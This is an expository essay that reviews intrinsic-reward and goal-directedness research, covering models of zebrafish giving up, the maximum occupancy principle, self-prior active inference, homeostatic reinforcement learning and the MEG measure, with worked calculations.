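Several experiments show that the astrocytes help cause the switch. According to Janelia, where Mu and colleagues did the work, normal fish rarely pause, while fish with overactive astrocytes spent more than half their time passive. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, replicated the basic finding and separated two phases, in which the fish first swim harder and then stop. A drug that blocks the astrocytes' calcium response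 reduced the stopping but not the initial effort. Because the drug may also affect other cells, the researchers bred fish whose astrocytes pump calcium out, and these fish stayed passive for less time. The astrocytes release ATP, which enzymes outside the cells turn into adenosine, and the adenosine acts on the neurons that suppress swimming.

### A reward made from two memories

Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, looked for an intrinsic reward that would make a simulated fish alternate in the same way. Their reward, 3M-Progress (Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress), uses two forward models, which they call memories. These are networks that predict the next observation from the current observation and action. The prior memory learns in an ordinary environment, where swimming works, and then stays frozen.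 The online memory starts with random weights in the open loop and keeps learning from recent experience there.

Suppose the stripes drift by 1 unit per step, and a swimming stroke normally cancels the drift. For a stroke, the prior memory predicts a movement of 0. The online memory has learned to predict 1, because strokes no longer do anything. When the agent rests, both predict 1. The mismatch is the squared difference between the two predictions, so it is 1 for swimming and 0 for resting. In general,

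$$\epsilon_t\propto\lVert\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}}\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_{\text{old}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ are the predictions of the prior and online memories. (If each memory gives a normal distribution with the same fixed variance, this is also proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.)

The agent compares the mismatch with its own running average, and the size of the difference is the reward:

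$$\hat\epsilon_t=(1-\gamma)\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}+\gamma\,\epsilon_t,\qquad r_t=|\hat\epsilon_t-\epsilon_t|.$$

Keller and colleagues set $\gamma=0.99$. In the formula as printed, this puts 99% of the weight on the newest value, so almost none of the old average remains after one step. But they describe $\gamma$ as a timescale, so 0.99 is more likely to be the weight on the old average, and the calculations here assume that it is.

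An agent that has rested for a long time has a running average near 0. If it starts to swim, the mismatch jumps to 1 and the first stroke earns 0.99. The average then rises, and after 69 steps of swimming the reward has halved. By then resting earns as much as swimming, and soon it earns more. Because the reward uses the absolute value of the mismatch, the agent is rewarded for a change in either direction. Without the absolute value, it would be rewarded only for mismatch below the average, which would favour rest.

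Unlike a learning-progress reward, this one does not fade as the agent learns, because the prior memory never changes.

The formula does less to determine how long each bout of swimming or rest should last. If the agent can switch freely between a mismatch of 0 and 1, switching at every step gives an average reward of about 0.50 per step. Bouts of 100 steps give 0.46, bouts of 500 give 0.20, and never switching gives nothing in the long run. The running average therefore makes very long bouts less rewarding, but something else, perhaps the body's momentum or the policy network's memory, has to stop the agent from switching too rapidly.

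### The simulated fish and its training

The zebrafish's body is a chain of six segments with motors at its five joints. The physics simulator includes the forces of water. The agent receives small images and the positions and speeds of its joints. Its policy is a recurrent network.

To build the prior memory, Keller and colleagues let a swimmer move freely over the drifting stripes and gave it an external reward for approaching a target in front of it. Episodes were long enough for it to reach the target and rest, so the memory covered both swimming and resting. They then trained a new policy in the open loop, with the head fixed in place. They argue that the earlier reward does not affect this second stage, because only the forward model carries over. But the reward did affect which experiences the forward model learned from. If the prior memory had included no resting, the model might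 predict resting badly, and then resting would produce a mismatch too.

In the second stage, the agent also receives a penalty proportional to the square of its motor forces, which Keller and colleagues added so that it would try being passive. The agent can compute this penalty from its own actions, so it counts as intrinsic here, but it still favours passive behaviour. In the simple calculation above, a penalty of 0.4 for each swimming step would lower the best share of time spent swimming from 50% to 40%.

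### Alternation between swimming and rest

Keller and colleagues trained other agents in the same open-loop environment, each rewarded for one of prediction error, random network distillation, disagreement between models, or learning progress. Each changed its strategy for a while during training, then settled on swimming all the time or not at all. The 3M-Progress agent began alternating between swimming and resting by about 10 million steps and kept doing so. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)* (Hadi, 2026) summarises a talk in which Keller showed the agent swimming in short bursts between longer rests, much like the record from a real fish.

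They score the resemblance by correlating swimming power around each transition, using a window of 20 seconds for the 11 fish and 20 simulation steps for the agent. The correlation measures the shape of a transition rather than the length of the bouts. It is a lenient test, because a curve that fell steadily through the whole window would still have a correlation of 0.87 with one that dropped abruptly in the middle.

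A later version of the paper, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, correctly emphasises that no behavioural or neural data went into the training, but the designers knew what the fish did. They chose the absolute value so that the agent would keep returning to actions with a large mismatch, and the motor cost so that it would also rest. The reward therefore favoured alternating between the two, which is what the agent did. The other agents are still useful as controls. They had the same body and motor cost but did not show this pattern, so neither of those is enough to produce it.

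The simulation also lacks the regime shift that the fish experiences. A fish goes from closed to open loop during an experiment and gives up within tens of seconds. The agent starts in the open loop with an untrained policy and spends millions of steps learning what to do there. Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI* describes the virtual fish as acting like a real one "without any prior training", which is true only in the sense that nobody showed it how real fish behave.

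Keller and colleagues do not report what the trained agent does if swimming starts to work again. A real fish would go back to steady swimming. The policy does not receive the reward as an input, so within a run it can detect the change only through its observations and its recurrent state. If the agent kept stopping and starting on the old schedule, its passivity would be a habit learned in the open loop, largely unrelated to whether swimming was having any effect.

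### Matching units to brain cells

The brain recordings cover about 300,000 cells. Keller and colleagues align the recordings around each transition and average them, and do the same for the units in the agent's networks. They then pair each brain cell with the one artificial unit whose activity correlates best with it. Many studies of this kind instead fit a weighted combination of units to each cell, which gives the model more freedom to fit the recordings.

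A model cannot be expected to predict a fish's brain activity better than another fish's brain does, so the match between fish serves as the ceiling. The correlations are first corrected for noise in the recordings. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) sets out the calculation, which divides the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the raw correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the corrected value is $0.6/\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.95.

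For these fish, the ceiling is nearly 100%. The 3M-Progress agent comes close to it, and Keller and colleagues conclude that the agent captures nearly all the variance any model could explain. It scores better than both the agents with other rewards and an untrained network with the same architecture. The untrained network is an important control because choosing the best of several hundred units will produce some good correlations by chance.

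However, the brain activity in this experiment is simple. Hadi points out that two patterns over time (principal components) account for nearly all of the variance, and Keller agreed that this makes the ceiling easier to reach. One pattern is high while the fish struggles, like the activity of the norepinephrine neurons. The other builds up as the fish gets closer to giving up, like the calcium in the astrocytes. A network whose units mix these two patterns in various proportions will match most of the brain, so matching 300,000 cells is much weaker evidence than passing 300,000 separate tests.

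The agent also has an obvious reason to develop both curves. Part of its network learns to predict future reward, and to do that well it has to track the mismatch and the running average. The running average rises during swimming and falls during rest, as Mu and colleagues found in the astrocytes. The match is therefore less surprising, though it does confirm that the training produced the expected signals.

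An agent can predict neural activity fairly well without behaving like a fish. According to Hadi, Keller reported that the agent rewarded for prediction error predicts about 60% of the neural variance, although it never alternates. Keller thinks models should have to match behaviour as well as brain activity. This rule is sensible and excludes all the other agents in the study, but two models that satisfy it may still work in different ways.

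### Whether the fish computes this reward

Carnegie Mellon University quotes Aran Nayebi, who supervised the project with Leo Kozachkov, as saying that the glia are the circuit that "computes the mismatch". The biological experiments support the narrower claim that norepinephrine neurons respond to failed swims, and that astrocytes add up these neurons' signals and help to stop the swimming. The accumulated signal affects the fish's behaviour within seconds, whereas the agent's mismatch feeds into a reward that changes the policy's weights over millions of steps. The recordings cannot show whether the fish uses its signal as a reward, because a signal that only switched swimming off would rise and fall in the same way.

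Keller and colleagues tested a model of that simpler kind, based on the circuit that Mu and colleagues described. It has no reward and does not learn. It calculates an error by multiplying the remaining drift by the fish's swimming effort. With a drift of 1 and an effort of 1, a working stroke cancels the drift and the error is 0. In the open loop, the error is 1. The model adds up the error over time in a leaky total. While that total is above a threshold, a second total grows, and when the second passes its own threshold, swimming stops. The error is zero during rest, so both totals drain and the model starts to swim again.

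This controller matched the brain recordings less well than the 3M-Progress agent did, but it has only a handful of internal signals to pair with each cell, while the agent's networks have hundreds of units. A fairer test would train a recurrent network like the agent's to copy the controller's switching, then compare that network's units with the recordings. If it matched them as well as the agent did, the recordings would give no reason to prefer an explanation based on the agent's reward.

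Changing the strength of the feedback could distinguish 3M-Progress from the controller. Suppose each stroke moves the stripes twice as far as normal. The prior memory predicts a movement of 0, while the online memory learns to predict 1 unit in the other direction, so the mismatch is as large as in the open loop. An agent trained with 3M-Progress under this feedback should alternate again. The controller does not respond to overshoot, so it should keep swimming, as should an animal that gives up only when its efforts fail.

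The agent's intrinsic reward also contains nothing about position, so it leaves out the ordinary reason for swimming. In the closed loop, the two memories come to make the same predictions whether the agent swims or rests, so the mismatch is near zero for every action and the motor cost makes resting the better choice. In the open loop, the agent swims because swimming changes the mismatch. Real fish swim steadily in the closed loop, as if trying to hold their position, and stop for a time when swimming no longer achieves that. This fits the definition of goal-directed behaviour used here.

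Giving up may also have a simpler purpose. Mu and colleagues suggest that it could save energy or let an animal regroup between attempts. An agent penalised only for using energy would stop for good, as Keller and colleagues expected when they included one as a control. An agent that had the goal of holding its position, was penalised for each stroke and predicted that swimming might start to work again would have a reason both to stop and to retry. Keller and colleagues did not test that combination.

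In *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, the norepinephrine neurons involved in the response to futility also contribute to the brain's response to low oxygen. Stimulating them for a minute changed swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does. The review *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes older larvae that stop moving after inescapable shocks and have unusually high activity in a different brain region, the ventral habenula. Zebrafish may therefore give up through more than one mechanism.

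An experiment on the agent could at least show whether its internal signals have the same function as the astrocytes. Chen and colleagues changed the astrocytes and saw the fish's behaviour change. The equivalent would be to hold the agent's slowly rising component at a low value during a run. If the agent then kept swimming, that would show that the component normally helps cause it to stop. Keller and colleagues compare the curves but report no such intervention.

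### A different reward for fruit flies

The same group has since applied the approach to fruit flies. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, which shares its main title with the later zebrafish version, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 20 intrinsic rewards in a detailed simulation of a fly's body. Every tenth of a second, the agent picked one of seven movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. The researchers then froze each policy and placed the simulated fly on a ball in darkness, to match an experiment with nine real flies.

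In the real flies, activity in one small brain region predicts whether a turn will be to the left or right 8 to 15 seconds in advance, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. Nine of the 20 rewards failed before this comparison because their agents never turned or turned in only one direction. The best overall match came from DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning distinguishable skills and does not use a frozen memory of a normal environment.

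The DIAYN agent matches the fly less closely than it first appears. The agent's internal state predicts turns with 82.1% accuracy, well above the fly's figure. Its recent movements alone give 74.7%, compared with 60.5% for the fly. Kutscher and colleagues stress that the ratio of the two accuracies is the same for both, about 1.10. But chance alone gives 50% accuracy, and the ratio of the accuracies above chance is 1.57 for the fly and 1.30 for the agent.

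Each DIAYN agent keeps one skill for a whole 30-minute run, and some skills make the agent turn mostly to one side. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that the internal state may predict turns because it represents this lasting strategy. They note that individual flies also tend to favour one side. The early signal might then reflect a stable preference, in the agent and perhaps in the fly, rather than a decision made 8 seconds before a turn.

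## Goal-like behaviour in agents given no goal

An agent can be rewarded for the variety of its actions and states, which is a simpler idea than DIAYN's reward for distinguishable skills. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) call this the maximum occupancy principle in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. Their agents eat, escape and keep a pole from falling, even though they get no reward for doing so.

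### Paying for variety

The reward at each step is

$$r_t=-\alpha\ln\pi(a_t|s_t)-\beta\ln p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The first term is the surprise of the agent's action under its policy, and the second is the surprise of the state that follows. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term counts. With $\alpha=1$, the first term is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, for an action that the policy picks one time in ten, and zero for an action that it always picks. The agent can't keep this term high by always picking its rarest action, because that action would then no longer be rare. On average the first term equals the entropy of the policy, which is highest when all available actions are equally likely.

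The logarithm follows from three requirements. The reward for a path should fall as the path becomes more probable, it should change smoothly, and the average reward for a two-step path should be the sum of the averages for its steps. Probabilities multiply along a path, and only a logarithm turns that product into a sum. Unlike a reward based on visit counts, this reward doesn't depend on what the agent has already seen, so it doesn't shrink in familiar surroundings.

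The value $V(s)$ of a state is the largest discounted total the agent can expect from there. A Bellman equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. In most of the experiments $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, so only the variety of actions counts. If moves are also deterministic, the equation and the best policy are

$$V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{\gamma V(s_a)},\qquad \pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{\gamma V(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{\gamma V(s_b)}},$$

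where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Every available action adds a term to the sum, so a state is worth more when it offers more actions and when those actions lead to valuable states. To find the values, a program starts from arbitrary guesses and applies the first formula to every state again and again. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always converges on the same solution.

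### Why the agent stays alive

Suppose an agent always has five actions, all of them harmless, and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state then has the same value, which satisfies $V=\ln 5+0.9V$, so

$$V=\frac{\ln 5}{0.1}\approx 16.1.$$

Death is an absorbing state, meaning the agent can never leave it. The only action available there is to stay, and a choice with one option has no entropy, so death has a value of 0.

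Suppose the agent is on a ledge where one of its five actions is fatal and the other four lead permanently back to safe ground. Each safe action gets a weight of $e^{0.9\times 16.09}$, which without rounding is $5^9$, or 1,953,125. The fatal action gets a weight of $e^0=1$. The agent therefore steps off the ledge with a probability of 1 in 7,812,501, although no term in its reward refers to survival.

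The agent avoids death only because it looks far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.5, living is worth 3.2, each safe action has a weight of 5, and the agent steps off one time in 21. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) likewise attributes the goal-like behaviour of these agents to the long-term part of the objective, which restrains their tendency to maximize entropy at each step.

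A different choice shows that survival is only a means for this agent. Suppose one door leads to the safe world with five actions, and another leads to a room with twenty actions where the agent dies after eight steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fatal room is worth $\ln 20\times(1-0.9^8)/0.1$, or about 17.1, while the safe world is worth 16.1. The agent therefore enters the fatal room about 70% of the time.

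The designers also influence survival by deciding which actions a dead agent has. If a dead agent had five actions that did nothing, being dead would also be worth 16.1, and the agent would have no reason to avoid dying. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues make a related point about a common variant of the reward, which measures entropy relative to a uniformly random policy. This variant subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions, so a living agent with five actions could earn at most $\ln 5-\ln 5=0$ per step, the same as a dead one. Its best policy is then a random walk, whether or not there are cliffs.

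### Feeding, fleeing and balancing

In the first experiment, an agent lives in a grid of four rooms, each with a small food source in one corner. It has nine actions, including staying put. It can store up to 100 units of energy, loses one per step, and dies when it has none left. In the main example, each visit to food adds 10 units. Over 50,000 steps, the agent used all four rooms. When its energy was down to 5 and food was near, its policy in some squares put almost all the probability on the action leading to the food. A random walker died before it had seen much of the grid. An agent rewarded for surviving and eating stayed close to one food source most of the time, even though it acted at random often enough that its lifespan was similar to the first agent's.

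In the second experiment, a mouse shares a grid with a cat that tends to move towards it. The mouse has one source of food and a home that the cat cannot enter. The mouse often lured the cat round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving. It circled the obstacle about equally often in each direction, whereas a mouse rewarded with 1 point for each step it survived went clockwise up to 90% of the time.

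The third has a pole hinged to a cart. The agent can push the cart hard or gently to either side, or do nothing, and the run ends if the pole tilts by more than 36 degrees or the cart hits a border. The agent kept the pole up while swinging it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as dancing. An agent rewarded for being alive held the pole nearly upright.

The agent eats food and flees cats even though nothing in its reward singles out either. It also behaves more variably than an agent that isn't rewarded for variety, but that is unsurprising. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), the preprint of the same work, attributes the eating and fleeing to the agent's internal energy level and to the existence of states it cannot leave. Different dangers call for different behaviour, and the agent becomes predictable only when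 it is near one of them. For example, a simulated four-legged robot that started far from food went straight to it, then wandered off in all directions after its first meal.

Another experiment shows the risk of naming a goal too quickly. An agent can open or shut a fence that confines a randomly moving pet. When the variety of states counts as much as the variety of actions in the agent's reward ($\beta=1$), the agent keeps the fence open nearly all the time, so the pet roams free. With $\beta=0$, the fence is open about half the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the first agent's behaviour a basic form of altruism, though they put "altruistic" in quotation marks. The pet's position is part of the agent's state, so a roaming pet raises the agent's own reward. The agent would have had the same reason to open the fence for a piece of litter blowing about the yard if the litter's position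 had been part of its state instead.

In all these experiments, a single state description contains everything that matters. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that observe only part of their surroundings and must track what is probably true. These agents also switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on both their energy and their beliefs. Such switching isn't thorough investigation, since an agent following the principle in Viteri and colleagues' test read an unknown bit only a third of the time.

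### An agent that learns what is normal

Infants reach for things on their skin without any reward. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does something similar. It learns a probability distribution, called the self-prior, of how often each combination of sensations occurs, and plans actions that will make its sensations probable under that distribution. This is close to the reward in SMiRL, except that the self-prior covers the agent's whole history instead of restarting with each episode.

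In the simple version, the agent's right hand can be in any of five positions, numbered 0 to 4. Positions 1, 2 and 3 lie over the left arm, which has three touch sensors. Each sensor is either on or off, so there are eight patterns of touch and 40 combinations of touch and hand position. A sticker on the arm keeps the sensor beneath it switched on. At each step, the agent can move its hand one position left or right or keep it still, and it compares all 81 four-step plans.

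At the start, all 40 combinations were equally probable, so no plan was better than another and the agent ignored a sticker. Kim and colleagues then let the hand move at random for 10,000 steps with no sticker. The agent learned that it feels a touch where its hand is and nowhere else. When a sticker appeared at position 1 while the hand was at position 4, the agent felt a touch away from its hand. It moved its hand to position 1, where the combination of touch and hand position was familiar again. When the sticker moved to position 3, the hand followed.

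A rough calculation shows how strong this pull can be. The agent already knows the rules exactly, so it has nothing to learn from the sticker, and each plan's score is the total surprise of its expected sensations. Suppose a familiar combination of sensations has a probability of 0.2 and an unfamiliar one 0.0001. The plan "left, left, left, stay" gives two unfamiliar combinations on the way and two familiar ones at the sticker. Keeping the hand still gives four unfamiliar ones. Under the agent's rule, replacing an unfamiliar combination with a familiar one makes a plan 2,000 times as likely, so the first plan is 4 million times as likely as the second.

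Kim and colleagues then left the sticker at position 3 for another 20,000 steps of random movement. Afterwards, the agent still reached for a sticker at position 1 but no longer reached consistently for one at position 3, because touching the sticker had become only slightly more familiar than leaving it alone. If the hand spent equal time everywhere, touching the sticker made up 20% of the agent's 30,000 experiences, 1.5 times the 13% spent with the hand at position 4 and the sticker at 3.

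The larger version has a jointed arm, a sheet of 80 by 30 touch sensors, and neural networks that learn the rules of movement. After 2,000 episodes, the agent reached for a sticker and kept its hand there for ten consecutive steps, which removed the sticker. Kim and colleagues ran 64 tests, one for each pairing of eight trained models with eight environments. The average mismatch fell as the hand reached the sticker and was lowest after the sticker was gone.

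In this version, the agent's own experience had less influence on what counted as normal. Half of the training episodes included a sticker, but the researchers selected the data for the self-prior so that only about 5% of the episodes in it did. They trained the policy on all the episodes, so the agent had practised with stickers long before the final test.

### Is the learned distribution a goal?

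Kim and colleagues argue that the agent sets its own standard, because nobody specified that it should remove stickers. This is fair with respect to the goal's content. The designers wrote the rule that the agent should return to familiar sensations, but in the simple version, the agent's experience determined which sensations were familiar. The self-prior is only a distribution, however, and does not make the agent do anything by itself. The agent had the same self-prior during the random movement and did not use it. The self-prior became a goal, in the sense used here, once the agent used it to compare plans, and the goal then changed with experience.

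This goal also differs from the one an observer would probably guess, which is to touch or remove stickers. If somebody removed the sticker after those last 20,000 steps, the agent would feel the same thing with its hand at position 3 as it used to feel when touching the sticker. That combination makes up 20% of its experience, while an empty arm with the hand at position 4 makes up only about 7%. The agent should therefore tend to put its hand where the sticker was, which an agent trying to touch or remove stickers would have no reason to do. Kim and colleagues do not report testing this.

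### When the designer sets the target

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the agent has an internal state, such as the amounts of food and water in its body, and a target for each amount. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, give the general formula. With the usual measure of distance, the agent's drive is

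$$d(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i^*-x_i)^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the level of resource $i$ and $x_i^*$ its target. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next. Take targets of 1 and 2, and suppose the agent's levels are 0.4 and 1.2. It is short by 0.6 and 0.8, so its drive is 1. Eating enough of the second resource to reach the target lowers the drive to 0.6 and earns 0.4. Eating the same amount again overshoots the target, takes the drive back to 1 and costs 0.4.

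Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, prove that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. In discrete time, the discounted rewards add up to

$$d_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}d_t.$$

The agent can't change its present drive $d_0$, so it gets the largest total reward by keeping its future drives small.

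In the original theory, the body did not change while the agent did nothing, so an agent that reached its targets once could stop for good. In the 2021 version, the levels drift, so the agent continues to have a reason to act. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, simulate an agent with target levels of 1 and 2 for two resources, which are at fixed places in a square. The agent starts with almost none of either and does not know where they are. After 6,000 steps, it is just beginning to hold the first resource near its target, and after 8,000 it is approaching the second target too. By 14,000 steps, its behaviour has settled, and it walks directly to whichever resource it needs.

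This agent gets no points from its surroundings, but its designer gave it a task by choosing the targets 1 and 2. If the designer changed the second target to 3, the agent would eat more of that resource. Kim and colleagues call such a motivation internal, because the agent computes it, but also extrinsic, because the standard comes from outside. The same is true of the simulated body that Pae added to the grid-world agent. Kim's agent has no such number to change, although a caregiver can shift its target by leaving a sticker on its arm. The agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues have no target level of energy, and they eat when low energy could cut short their future choices.

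### Attractors, regulated variables and goals

In all of these designs, an observer would see an agent return to the same places or conditions, but that alone is weak evidence of a goal. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl also returns to the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor. The chessboard robot that always presses "up" and "right" has an attractor in the top right-hand corner.

Unlike the marble, a thermostat acts against disturbances. If someone opens a window, the heater stays on for longer and the room remains near 20 degrees, so the temperature is a regulated variable. However, the thermostat's rule works only as long as switching the device on warms the room. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder.

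A person who wanted the room at 20 degrees would notice that the device was making things worse and turn it off. This person has a goal in the sense used here, because they change their action when the outcome requires it. The boundaries are not sharp. A thermostat that tried both settings and kept whichever one brought the room closer to 20 degrees would cope with the swap, so it would have a modest goal by this definition. A system can have a goal in this sense without consciously wanting the outcome or containing an explicit statement of it.

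### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a number for how strongly behaviour points to a goal. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is justified to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. A candidate goal takes the form of a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number. For every level of success that is possible under $U$, they take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming that only a perfect agent can have a goal. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

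$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(\ln\pi'(a_t|s_t)+\ln|A|\big)\Big],$$

where $\Pi_U$ is the set of those policies, $\pi$ is the agent's actual policy and $|A|$ is the number of actions. The formula finds the member of the set that best predicts the agent and compares it with a uniform guess.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right, each equally likely, and goes left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2=-0.50$. A uniform guess scores $\ln\frac12=-0.69$, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has the maximum MEG of 0.69.

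The same formula gives the scores of a mouse that always turns left, and shows what happens if someone changes where the cheese is:

| Mouse | Cheese always left | Cheese on a random side | Cheese always right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always turns left | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

When the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that seeks cheese gets the same score as one that only turns left. Putting the cheese on a random side separates the two completely. The last column looks odd because the measure has no sign, and a mouse that always avoids cheese is as predictable as one that always seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when a policy does worse than chance, which would change the last 0.69 to −0.69.

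The measure was tested in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. As the agent's policy became more random, its score fell towards zero. The score for the true goal also fell when the goal area grew from one square to four, because the agent could then more easily reach the goal by accident.

The agent on the ledge gets a low but positive score for survival. It picks the four safe actions almost equally often, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/4, and the MEG for that decision is $\ln5-\ln4$, or 0.22, out of a possible 1.61. On safe ground the agent picks all five actions equally often and scores zero. Both scores describe its behaviour accurately, but they don't show that it values survival only for the choices that survival brings. An experimenter would have to offer it something like the fatal room with twenty actions to find that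 out.

A system that scores zero may still have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for anything it cannot affect, so a zebrafish in the open loop would score zero for holding its position, however hard it swam to do so.

### Using a regime shift as a test

Swapping the chessboard robot's left and right controls would distinguish a goal from a habit like the mouse's of always going left. Any regime shift can do this if it changes which actions lead to the outcome but leaves the outcome achievable.

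Before the change, the experimenter should name the supposed outcome and state how the agent would behave if it were pursuing a goal and if it were following a habit. The agent then needs enough time to detect the new rules. If the chessboard robot presses "left" and again ends up in the right-hand corner, the outcome explains its behaviour better than the habit does. The experimenter can also leave the route unchanged and remove the agent's reason for taking it. The four-legged robot's behaviour fits this pattern, since it headed straight for food when it needed energy and wandered away after its first meal.

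Moving the sticker from position 1 to position 3 was a mild form of the route test, because the agent's actions still had the same effects. The hand had to move in the opposite direction to restore a familiar sensation, and it did. Suppose somebody swapped the left and right controls in the simple version, with the hand at position 4 and the sticker at 1. When the agent tried to go left, the control would push the hand right, and the hand would stay where it was because it can't move beyond position 4. The agent would keep trying, because its model of what each action does is fixed.

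A failure like this could come from an outdated model or from habit. Kim's agent would still choose "left" because its outdated model predicted that the hand would reach the sticker, but a habit would produce the same button presses. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could correct the agent's model, leave the self-prior unchanged and let the agent plan again. If the hand then went to the sticker, the error was in the model, not the goal. For the grid-world agents of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the equivalent test is to solve the Bellman equation again with the new rules. The homeostatic agent in the 2024 simulation updates its own model at every step, so it has the means to adapt by itself, though the resources in that experiment never moved.

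Retraining is a less convincing remedy because it would show that the training process can find a new route to the outcome, without showing that the trained policy can. The same limitation applies to the stored practice policies of Jin and colleagues' agent.

Passing the test can also be misleading, because an agent trained with both normal and swapped controls may have learned two habits and a rule for switching between them. The test therefore has to use a change the agent has not practised. SMiRL's agent in HauntedHouse found its way when the doors moved, but they had moved between episodes throughout its training.

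### Does every behaviour fit some goal?

One can always invent a utility function that an agent maximises. For example, the robot that presses "up" and "right" perfectly maximises a function that assigns high utility to pressing "up" and "right". If every policy has a goal in this sense, saying that an agent has a goal explains nothing about its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any measure must avoid this problem. They score behaviour against variables that exclude the agent's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they say that scoring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. Another option they mention is to penalise complicated utility functions.

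Excluding actions from the utility function is of limited help, because the actions can often be inferred from the states. If the reward can depend on time, a utility function can reward the robot for being on whichever square it occupied at each step. Such a function fits any fixed route perfectly without referring to any button. The experimenter therefore has to choose a narrow set of permitted utility functions.

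A regime shift is a better test of a candidate goal, provided that the goal stays fixed across the change. "Reach the right-hand corner" predicts what the robot will do after someone swaps the controls. Someone could invent "Reach the right-hand corner until noon and the left-hand corner after that" once the robot had failed, but it would have predicted nothing. Similarly, with MEG, fitting a new utility function after the shift would give the always-left mouse a high score for avoiding cheese. If the experimenter instead keeps the policy fitted while the cheese was on the left, that policy predicts that the mouse will go right when the cheese is moved there, but the mouse's first move is to the left.

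MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions where the agent has acted, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that interventions, such as those Kenton and colleagues considered in 2023, might separate true goals from ones that only happened to fit before a change, but they leave this to future work. Calculating MEG also requires being able to run various policies in the environment, and may take too much computation in large environments. If the experimenter leaves out the variable that the agent responds to, the score may be misleadingly low.

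Looking inside the agent could avoid some of these problems. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to a network's hidden states as well as its behaviour. In Kim's simple agent, the self-prior is a list of 40 probabilities, which an experimenter could edit directly. If the experimenter gave a touch at position 2 a high probability and everything else a low one, and the agent's hand then went to position 2 from either side, the list would be determining which outcome the agent seeks. In a trained neural network, nobody knows in advance which numbers to edit, or whether any group of them determines what the agent seeks.

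## Robots whose movement arises without a task

In the robots of Ralf Der, Georg Martius and their colleagues, a single-layer network turns sensor readings directly into motor commands, and a learning rule keeps changing the network while the robot moves. Unlike Kim's simple agent, which plans by comparing outcomes with a list of 40 probabilities, these robots have no such list and make no plans. They start at or near rest. Some begin to crawl or turn a wheel within seconds or minutes, while others take an hour to develop coordinated movement. Der and Martius have used two learning rules. The older one, homeokinesis, minimises an error, while differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP) has no stated objective.

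### Homeokinesis

In *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, Der (2008) presents homeokinesis as a counterpart to homeostasis, which keeps a body's condition steady. Homeokinesis keeps the body moving in a way that it can still control.

A simple example is a robot with one joint. Its sensor reading $x$ is the joint's angle, and its motor command is $y=\tanh(cx+h)$, where $c$ is the strength of the feedback, $h$ is a threshold, and tanh keeps the command between −1 and 1. A self-model predicts the next reading from the command. If the learning rule reduced only the prediction error, the joint could stay still, as an agent that minimises surprise does in a dark room.

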